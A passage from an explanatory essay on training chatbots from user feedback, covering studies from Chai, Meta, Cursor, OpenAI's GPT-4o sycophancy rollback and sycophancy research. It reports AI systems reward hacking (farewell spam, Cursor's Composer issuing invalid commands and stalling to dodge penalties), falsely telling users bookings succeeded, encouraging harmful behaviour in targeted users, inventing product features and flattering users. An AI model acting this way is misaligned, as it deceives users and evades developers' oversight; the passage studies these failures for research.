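Better verifiers will reduce these error rates, but some claims would be difficult even for a verifier that read search results perfectly. The simplest case is a claim that sources dispute, such as who the model was for the Statue of Liberty's face. Min and colleagues limited FActScore to biographies and Wikipedia because their definition assumes that whether a source supports a claim is not debatable and that sources don't conflict. A verdict of "conflicting evidence" describes the dispute accurately, but a developer must still decide what reward the claim should receive. The fairest answer might explain the disagreement, but a score based on the share of supported claims gives no particular credit for doing so.

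Recent events cause a different problem, because saved sources go out of date. Chen, Asai and colleagues saved their web pages before training, and Baidu's copy of Wikipedia dated from July 2025. "Queen Elizabeth II is Canada's head of state" was true until September 2022, and pages saved that summer would still support it. A live search avoids stale pages, but there may be few reliable reports in the first hours after an event.

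Other claims have no convenient source. Song and colleagues searched extensively for evidence that people in Japan had seen stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868, and found nothing for or against it. Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also lose the part that matters. One source may confirm that Chuck Norris won a karate championship in 1968, and another that he was regarded as a great martial artist, without either showing that the victory secured his reputation.

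Finally, an answer can mislead even though every claim in it is true. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England. It correctly says that she was queen, that her father's annulment put her status in doubt and that she was excluded from the succession, but it leaves out how she returned to the succession and came to the throne. FActScore does not penalise this omission, because it counts only the claims an answer makes and gives them equal weight. In the earlier warfarin example, an answer could state ibuprofen's usual dose and common side effects accurately but leave out the danger of taking it with warfarin. That answer would get full marks on a claim check but lose marks under the pharmacist's rubric.

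## The case for learning from users

The pharmacist who wrote the warfarin rubric had to guess what the person asking needed, whereas the daughter who asked the question knows. She can tell whether she understood the answer and whether it dealt with her father's back. If not, she may say so in her next message. Supporters of learning from users want to turn such reactions into a reward signal.

The questions users ask a chatbot are the ones it has to handle. Users also know what they wanted, while Project Lily's contractors have to infer it from the conversation. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, point out that a chatbot's present users are the closest available match to its future ones, and that learning from their reactions adds no labelling cost. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, argue that labellers'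 preferences often differ significantly from those of real users.

The earlier illustration called for six million ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about one message in 1,000. At that rate, ChatGPT's 900 million users would supply six million hearts after about seven replies each. However, the hearts would not be spread evenly over the 40,000 kinds of question, and most answers would get no reaction.

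### Three kinds of signal

User signals differ in how directly they express a judgement.

| Signal | Examples | What it can reveal | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit user feedback | Thumbs-up, heart, star rating | That someone liked or disliked an answer | Why, and what everyone else thought |
| Implicit user feedback | Correcting, rephrasing, copying, asking for another answer | What was wrong, or that the answer was worth keeping | Whether the user was right, and what inaction means |
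| Engagement signals | Conversation length, return visits | Whether people keep using the chatbot | Which answer was responsible, and whether it helped them |

Explicit user feedback is the easiest to interpret but is rare. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of only 1 to 3 per cent of users giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Engagement signals cover every conversation but are ambiguous. A user who sends forty messages about a tax form may be learning a lot, or the chatbot may keep getting the form wrong.

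### Early experiments with companions and small talk

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used its customers' behaviour to choose replies. A 6-billion-parameter language model wrote four possible replies to each message, and a small reward model picked the one to send. One set of training labels counted a reply as bad if the user left soon afterwards, and another did so if the user pressed a button to get a different reply.

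With 12 million examples of each kind, the labels based on leaving made conversations 50.9 per cent longer than they were without a reward model, and the retry labels made them 20.6 per cent longer. That comparison favours the first set, which rewarded the very thing the test measured. A separate 30-day test also counted how many new users came back:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length (%) | Change in users active on day 30 (%) |
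|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6 | +12.1 |
| The user will not ask for another reply | +3.6 | +24.7 |
| Both | +16.8 | +30.3 |

When each label was used alone, the ones that lengthened conversations most did least to bring users back. Conversation length is therefore an unreliable guide even to whether users return, which is another sign of engagement. Conversation length also depends on things other than the reply, since adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3 per cent.

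Chai's star ratings had a different weakness, which was that users gave the maximum of four stars 84 per cent of the time, so the top rating carried little information. Avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding the best ones. A reward model that predicted ratings of at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8 per cent, while one that predicted four-star ratings lengthened them by only 1.2 per cent, which is within the margin of error.

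Pang and colleagues examined how choosing replies by such signals affects their content. They used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a public research chatbot from Meta, and users' responses to them. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict whether a message would draw the desired response, then used it to choose among 20 candidate replies. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, and a language model counted undesirable traits. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons the chosen replies won minus the percentage they lost.

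| Response the classifier looked for | Lead (points) | Controversial (%) | Unfriendly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | | 17.0 | 9.0 |
| Any reply | −1.0 | 24.5 | 12.5 |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |

Provoking people can make them reply, which may explain the second row. The third row is more troubling for a developer, because crowdworkers liked its replies best overall even though more of them were unfriendly. Looking for joy halved the share of controversial replies, but Pang and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding controversy could keep a chatbot from discussing injustice or a user's misfortunes.

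### Hearts at Meta

Meta tried the approach on Meta AI, a general-purpose chatbot, in a study first released in May 2025. Users could press and hold a reply to add a heart. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. When the share of replies that a new user marked with a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 per cent higher, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-up. People who enjoy a chatbot will probably both give hearts and return, so this correlation does not show that earning more hearts would keep more users.

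A heart is a reaction to a single answer, whereas a preference label compares two. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons and kept only one answer from each pair, marked good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3 per cent less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs.

For the main reward model, they assembled a million examples from real conversations. Because hearts were so rare, they raised the share of replies with hearts from 0.1 to 10 per cent. The reward model then learned to predict the probability of a heart, but its predictions applied to this enriched mixture and not to real traffic. Odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, give the correction:

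odds of a heart in the training data = 0.1/0.9 = 1/9

odds of a heart in real traffic = 0.001/0.999 = 1/999

(1/9)/(1/999) = 111

The enrichment multiplied the odds of a heart by 111, so dividing a prediction's odds by 111 undoes it. A predicted probability of 50 per cent has odds of 1, which become 1/111, or a probability of about 0.9 per cent. That is about nine times the probability for an average reply. This correction assumes that Meta left out replies without hearts at random. It does not change which of two replies scores higher, so a developer can use the raw scores to choose between replies, but not as real-world probabilities.

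Han and colleagues then tested the reward model on ten versions of the chatbot that they had not trained to earn hearts. They averaged the reward model's scores for each version over 10,000 prompts and compared the averages with the change in hearts when real users tried that version. The correlation was 0.95, high enough for the score to be a useful warning before a release.

Training against the score is a harder test. The researchers started with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and used two other reward models trained on labellers' judgements, one for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and one for safety (weighted 0.3). They varied only the weight on hearts. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

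| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger rise amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller rise is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 19 per cent. The paper's introduction says that the training maintained helpfulness and safety, but both measures got worse.

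Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4 and 16 per cent, but percentages mean little on a scale with no natural zero. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the aggressive version's deficit of 0.25 implies that labellers would prefer the baseline's answer about 56 per cent of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52 per cent. Safety probably suffered because people rarely give a heart to a refusal, even an appropriate one, so the reward model learned to give refusals lower scores.

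The goodbyes are a case of reward hacking. Users often gave a heart to close a conversation warmly, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Unlike BlenderBot's classifiers, which had favoured replies that kept people talking, Meta's favoured replies that sounded like an ending. The aggressive version began saying things like "Bye! Sending Love!" when nobody was leaving, and sometimes repeated its farewell turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

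Training on hearts mostly changed the chatbot's tone. Replies became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Cheerfulness can become sycophancy, as it did in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

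### When silence is not disapproval

Meta's reward model treated every reply without a heart as a negative example, although many of those replies must have satisfied their readers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, identify this as one of two problems with learning from behaviour. The other is that some answers are much more likely than others to prompt a reaction, regardless of quality. People often copy a useful factual answer into a document, but rarely copy a pleasant reply from a casual chat.

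Suppose users like 70 per cent of a chatbot's answers to factual questions and 70 per cent of its replies in casual chat. They are ready to copy 60 per cent of factual answers but only 5 per cent of chat replies, and they copy an answer only if they also like it. For 1,000 answers of each kind, the four possible groups are:

| Group | Factual answers | Chat replies | Copied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked, and user ready to copy | 420 | 35 | Yes |
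| Liked, but user not inclined to copy | 280 | 665 | No |
| Disliked, though user would have copied a good answer | 180 | 15 | No |
| Disliked, and user not inclined to copy | 120 | 285 | No |

A reward model that counted every uncopied answer as bad would rate the factual answers twelve times as highly as the chat replies, although users liked both equally often overall. Among the uncopied answers, users liked 280 of the 580 factual answers (48 per cent) and 665 of the 965 chat replies (69 per cent).

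Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, estimates the chance that the user liked each answer and the chance that the user was ready to react. From these it calculates how likely an uncopied answer is to belong to each of the last three groups. An uncopied chat reply from the example would count as 69 per cent liked and 31 per cent disliked. The method then updates both estimates using these fractional labels and repeats the process.

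The researchers tested the method on three datasets with known true labels, after hiding many of the positive labels to imitate users who stay silent. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 when they are perfect and 0 when they are no better than always guessing the average.

| Dataset | Silence counted as dislike | Best earlier method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
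| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Earlier methods that do not treat silence as dislike already achieved most of the improvement. Removing either correction still lowered R² on PKU-SafeRLHF, to 0.68 without the correction for satisfied but silent users and to 0.65 without the adjustment to estimates of readiness.

Real logs would be harder to correct. Users would copy 3.5 per cent of chat replies if they liked 70 per cent and copied 5 per cent of those, but also if they liked 5 per cent and copied 70 per cent of those. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the method has already estimated the groups correctly, which a developer could check only by asking some of the silent users. The proof also assumes that copying always signals approval, but people sometimes copy an answer by mistake or to show a friend how bad it is.

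### What people write next

Users can explain in a follow-up message what was wrong with an answer, which a missing heart does not show. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages and found that 82 per cent expressed no clear judgement of the previous answer, 17 per cent were negative and 1 per cent were positive. In most of the neutral messages, the user moved on to a new request.

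Dissatisfied messages also outnumber satisfied ones in Shi and colleagues' analysis of WildChat, but by a smaller margin (27,711 to 8,186). They counted humour and the sharing of personal details as signs of satisfaction, along with thanks and praise. The balance between good and bad feedback therefore depends heavily on how researchers define each.

Peng and colleagues turned these messages into training data without having labellers compare answers. A language model rated each message on a five-step scale from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction, with a relevant follow-up question counted as mildly positive. They discarded the neutral messages and used the remaining 186,000 examples to train reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

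The larger model scored 65.6 per cent on a test of choosing correct answers, against 64.4 per cent for the best conventional reward model. On difficult pairs of answers designed to expose a bias towards style and length, it scored 69.7 per cent against 62.8. It did worse on RewardBench, a broader test, with 86.0 per cent against 95.1. Peng and colleagues attribute the good results to users' complaints about long but wrong answers. The underlying language model may also have helped, since it was newer than those behind the conventional reward models.

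In one experiment, drawing the same amount of data from ten times as many people produced a better reward model, which supports the claim that a varied crowd teaches more than a small one. Another experiment tested the effect of correcting users' complaints about some refusals that the researchers' language model considered justified. The corrections changed only 572 labels, about 0.3 per cent of the total, but they largely determined how cautious the reward model was. Without them, the smaller model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4 to 28.5 per cent, while its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request rose from 72.0 to 97.0 per cent.

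A single message may also contain several kinds of feedback. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who corrects a fact, points out a length limit, asks for a kitchen analogy and requests an unrelated poem. Their method separates these before training. The correction and the length limit change the chatbot's default behaviour, because any good answer to the original request would have respected them. A second component learns when an optional refinement such as the analogy would suit a new question. The request for a poem has no effect. If training treated the whole message as one correction, people who had never asked for kitchen analogies might start receiving them.

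Researchers disagree about whether follow-up messages are too noisy to reliably improve a chatbot. In Peng and colleagues' own test, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with their reward model raised its average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6.

### Mouse movements and gaze

In a June 2026 study, Chang and colleagues looked for signals from people who neither click nor comment. Their dataset covers 1,336 question-and-answer tasks by 59 paid crowdworkers, who chose a topic they wanted to learn about and questioned one or two chatbots. About ten times a second, the software recorded the mouse position and used a webcam to estimate where the person was looking.

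On the 695 tasks that showed two answers side by side, reward models given only the text predicted the preferred answer about 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64 per cent. People tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read further into it. Mouse data was most informative for long answers, because readers had to scroll.

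The researchers then used the predictions to train eight small language models. An AI judge scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after this training. The average gain was 0.12 points with text-only predictions and 0.35 with mouse data. Adding gaze data cut the gain to 0.19, perhaps because webcam estimates of gaze are noisy. Training on the crowdworkers' stated preferences raised scores by only 0.11, but the comparison is not direct because the training on predictions gave more weight to confident ones.

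These crowdworkers had to spend at least 90 seconds questioning the chatbots and knew they would have to give an opinion. An ordinary user may skim, leave the mouse still or use a phone. A reader may also linger over a paragraph because it is confusing. Chang and colleagues warn that their findings could encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent.

### Users who can see the result

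Users' reactions are most informative when users can tell whether the answer worked. Programmers often can, and Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains on their behaviour directly. Its Tab model suggests the next edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

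0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent. Using a more elaborate version of this reward, Cursor produced a model that made 21 per cent fewer suggestions with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had far fewer bad ones to dismiss.

Cursor later extended the method to Composer, which carries out longer coding tasks, and can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that edits stayed in the programmer's code 2.28 per cent more often and that dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13 per cent.

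Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model began to issue such commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues argue, plausibly, that such tricks are harder to get away with when real people are trying to finish their work. But Cursor's staff discovered the second trick by monitoring how often the model edited code, not through users' complaints.

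Many people who ask a chatbot for advice can't test the answer as a programmer can by running code. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied this problem using small language models that trained each night on the day's apparent successes. In a simulated shop, where customers knew whether the purchase was right, one method of interpreting their reactions kept four of five models close to the best achievable result for two weeks. In a customer-service simulation, customers saw the conversation but not the company's database, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had done what they asked. The program interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80 per cent of the examples it chose for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

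## Does user approval track accuracy?

Training on user approval can make a chatbot accurate only if users can tell right answers from wrong ones and reward the right ones even when they are unwelcome. Those simulated customers could not tell them apart. OpenAI has observed that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which is a reason for optimism, but it has also published the best-known account of user approval being misleading.

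### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the ratings, choices and usage of a small number of people trying the new version with those of other users. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before its release said this one's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests that could have blocked the release measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to choose between the testers' doubts and the users' approval. It chose the users'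 approval and released the model.

OpenAI finished releasing the new version on Friday 25 April. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to change the model's standing instructions in response, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller account on 2 May, it initially assessed that the update's changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI did not attribute the problem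 to the ratings alone, and it published no comparison of the update with and without them, so outsiders cannot tell how much they contributed.

The A/B test is more informative. OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to train the model and to help decide whether to release it. If users like flattery, the ratings favour a flattering model both times, so using them in the release decision can't catch the mistake made in training. User feedback had some value as a warning, since it was among the signals OpenAI monitored over the weekend before the rollback. The account establishes that users' first reactions can favour a chatbot with poor judgement, but it gives no figures for factual errors, so it doesn't establish that they can favour one that gets facts wrong.

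### A more accurate chatbot that people liked less

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured both accuracy and approval for four versions of a chatbot. All four used GPT-5.4-mini and differed only in their standing instructions. The baseline had no special instructions. The "objective" persona had to judge claims on their merits, remain respectful, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The "soft-sycophantic" persona was supportive and criticised gently, and the "hard-sycophantic" persona put agreement ahead of accuracy.

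The researchers measured accuracy with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and had a simulated user repeatedly push for a different answer. They measured approval in a separate study, in which 200 people each discussed three policy questions (social media moderation, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one of the personas. The last column of the table compares each persona's satisfaction rating, on a five-point scale, with that of the objective persona.

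| Persona | General knowledge, no pressure (%) | TruthfulQA, under pressure (%) | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0 | 81.9 | |
| Baseline | 54.3 | 59.6 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6 | 44.7 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6 | 8.7 | +0.52 |

Participants also found the objective persona less respectful than the others and trusted it less than the baseline. In another study, 198 people each wrote two complaint emails, one about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from a persona. Those with the objective persona added the most words, but the final emails were about equally good in all four groups.

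The study does not show that people prefer false answers, because the participants discussed opinions and edited emails and never saw the TruthfulQA answers. The instructions also changed the chatbot's tone along with its readiness to agree, so people may have disliked the way the objective persona disagreed. The hard version of the sycophantic persona kept almost none of its correct answers under pressure, yet people were about as satisfied with it as with the baseline. Satisfaction seems to have depended on the chatbot's manner, and a developer who saw only the ratings would not have known that one version's accuracy was 51 points lower than another's.

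### When people choose between factual answers

There is less evidence about factual answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 conversations in which people had chosen between chatbots' replies. Only 12 of the replies examined made factual claims, and nine of those contained an error. The errors were mostly plausible, such as a number that was slightly off or an invented book by a real author. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. One user, an expert on Italian comics who could catch errors, kept testing the chatbot until it made something up. Another asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda, and so would have penalised them. Twelve replies are too few to estimate a rate.

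*Search Arena* (2025) provides a larger test. It analysed people's choices between chatbots that search the web and cite sources, which readers can open to check whether they support a claim. Answers with more supporting citations did better (a coefficient of 0.29 in a statistical model of the votes), but irrelevant citations helped almost as much (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Users seem to have rewarded answers for looking well sourced, much as crowdworkers rewarded an assertive tone.

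On *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, users clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. Length also influenced them less, with a coefficient of 0.14 compared with 0.33 in *Search Arena*. The users' expertise probably explains some of this difference, but people looking for papers to read also have more reason to open the cited ones.

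A developer might therefore want to give more weight to users who know the subject, but asking users whether they know it would be a poor way to find them. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people searching for information with a chatbot. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who felt familiar with the topic were less likely to reach the right answer, as were people who trusted the chatbot more. Scepticism and digital literacy helped people reach it.

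### What users can and cannot check

Users can test some answers for themselves, as when a cook sees whether a cake rises or Cursor's customers see whether code runs. But their approval covers only the part they tested. Code can run without errors and still expose a password, and badly preserved beans can taste fine while containing the toxin that causes botulism. An answer about tenancy law or a medieval battle may have no visible result at all, and the user asked because they didn't know the answer.

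Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a chatbot learns when users can't see what it has done. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one scenario, the user wanted to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers had an AI judge remove harmful conversations from the training data, the false confirmations stopped, but the chatbot began talking users out of booking. This was harder to detect because raising doubts about the weather in New York, for example, can look like ordinary advice.

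A second scenario involved simulated users with problems such as drug use. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a few rewarded encouragement of their harmful behaviour. Even when only 2 per cent rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while treating everyone else properly. An average over all users would hide this almost completely. In this set-up the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy. Mixing in safety training did little to prevent the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the data.

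The experiment can't show how many real people would reward such advice, because Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions for these users. It does show that a chatbot can learn to give such advice even when few users reward it. The chatbot also had clues about which users would do so, and it might not have these in practice.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, removed those clues. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested the model on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were to blame. Before training, it sided with 34 per cent of the posters whom the forum had judged to be at fault. That figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of training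 users who wanted validation. Without such users, it did not change.

The model had become more likely to side with everyone, including people who asked it to be honest, though it was no worse at telling who was at fault. Across the main runs, its support for posters at fault rose by 11 points when they asked for honesty and by 13 when they didn't. So if a chatbot can't tell which users want comfort, those users' ratings will also affect its answers to people who want the truth.

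### Whether preferences teach flattery

These experiments build on an explanation of sycophancy established mainly by Sharma, Tong and colleagues in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They found sycophancy in five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and looked for its source in the preference labels that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then predicted from these features which answer the crowdworker had chosen, and was right 71.3 per cent of the time.

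A single feature changed the chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive, but crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers. A simplified example shows how these two preferences can interact. Suppose that agreement and truthfulness would each raise an answer's chance from 50 to 56 per cent, which adds ln(0.56/0.44) ≈ 0.24 to its log-odds. If the user is right, an answer that is true and agrees beats one that is false and disagrees with probability

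1/(1 + exp(−0.48)) ≈ 0.62

If the user is wrong, the true answer has to disagree with them. The effects of accuracy and agreement on approval then cancel, and each answer wins half the time. The labels would therefore reward truth only when the user already believed it, and give no guidance when the user was mistaken.

The researchers also wrote answers to 266 misconceptions. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 rated a persuasive false answer above an unexplained correction 95 per cent of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually rated the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still rated the false answer higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred the explained correction overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. A chatbot can therefore win more approval for the truth by explaining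 it well, as long as readers can follow the argument.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a later theoretical paper, analyses how a preference for agreement in these comparisons can enter the reward model and then grow as the chatbot trains against it. It proposes a version of training that prevents any increase in agreement but otherwise keeps the chatbot as close as possible to the usual result.

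Two recent papers narrow the claim that preferences teach flattery. The first, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), points out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. An AI judge assessed how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement, in 41,783 examples from three datasets. These were the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which contains choices by people in five countries. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

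| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it comes from cases where agreement was right. But Chatbot Arena's figure of 23.4 is a serious exception for anyone who wants to train on users' reactions, because its votes came from ordinary users judging answers to their own questions. They favoured agreement most strongly when they were wrong about how to treat other people. Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured disagreement on such claims, so the result depends on who is choosing and what they are asked to do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a chatbot on any of these labels, and a small bias can grow in training,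 as the bias towards long answers does.

The second paper, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), examines how the behaviour changes during training. It tested three small models whose developers had released a copy from each training stage. It measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer when challenged, how often it agreed with an opinion the user had stated, and how much it flattered people who asked for advice. The table shows the results as percentages after supervised fine-tuning on example answers and after training on preferences.

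| Model | Abandons a correct answer | Shares the user's opinion | Flatters in advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4 → 48.0 | 91.8 → 91.8 | 76.6 → 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5 → 63.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 83.9 → 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9 → 45.1 | 84.8 → 92.0 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Across all nine, the average change was only about 0.3 points, and most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. Yang and colleagues also looked inside the models for a pattern of activity associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly the training data evoked it. Example answers and preference data evoked it to a similar degree, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many example answers.

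This is strong evidence about three models, but it doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. Many of the example answers were written by larger models that had gone through preference training, so the answers could have passed on a tendency to agree. In all three cases, the preferred answers in the data also evoked the sycophancy pattern more than the rejected ones. The preference stages used fixed sets of answer pairs, whereas OpenAI was training on the reactions of ChatGPT's users.

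Some of the disagreement comes from using "sycophancy" for two behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 model versions from five families on multiple-choice questions. When the question included a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B", every model moved towards the suggested answer, including those that had only been through pretraining. Giving way in conversation developed largely in later training. When the user objected to a correct answer without offering a reason, pretrained models mostly kept it, while every further-trained version gave it up more often. This increase usually began with training on example answers. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu family and added to it in an older OLMo family.

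For a developer, the origin of flattery may matter less than whether the reward signal removes it. Sharma and colleagues observed in 2023 that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning started. They argued that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy would have trained it out, which did not happen. OpenAI similarly explained that, in the GPT-4o update, other signals diluted the main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. User approval can do harm in this way even if it did not cause the sycophancy.

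### Waiting before asking

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this idea with chatbots that advised simulated shoppers. Shoppers scored 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if they bought a product that lacked a feature they needed. If they bought a suitable product, their score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid, so paying $800 when a suitable product was available for $600 scored 0.75.

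Training on ratings that the shoppers gave straight after the conversation raised their satisfaction, but their average score fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The researchers then showed the shoppers a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for a rating. Training on these later ratings raised both satisfaction and the score, and the chatbot said that none of the televisions was suitable. In a further study, real people who used the chatbot trained this way were also more satisfied and made better purchases.

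Waiting works here because the buyer eventually switches the television on, but many false beliefs are never tested that way. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-ups than average. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on the chatbot's words against their own values, or to have replaced their own moral judgements with the chatbot's. They stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Later feedback could therefore pick up a user's regret over sending a message, but it would miss a conspiracy theory that the user still believed.

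It would also miss most harm that depends on chance. Suppose a chatbot tells 1,000 people on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe for them, and this raises the number who have a serious bleed from 5 to 10 (these numbers are invented). A month later, 990 have no complaint, compared with 995 if the advice had been right. A developer would need medical records for large groups of users to notice the difference, whereas a pharmacist could have spotted the error by reading the answer.

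Long-term measures can also reward a chatbot for making people dependent on it, for example when a developer measures satisfaction by whether they come back. Williams and colleagues cite arguments that manipulation becomes a greater danger when training rewards results over a longer period, because the chatbot has more chances to influence the person who will rate it. Their own attempts to train over up to ten steps of conversation were too unstable to show whether this is true.

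## Do automated judges catch real errors, and can models exploit them?

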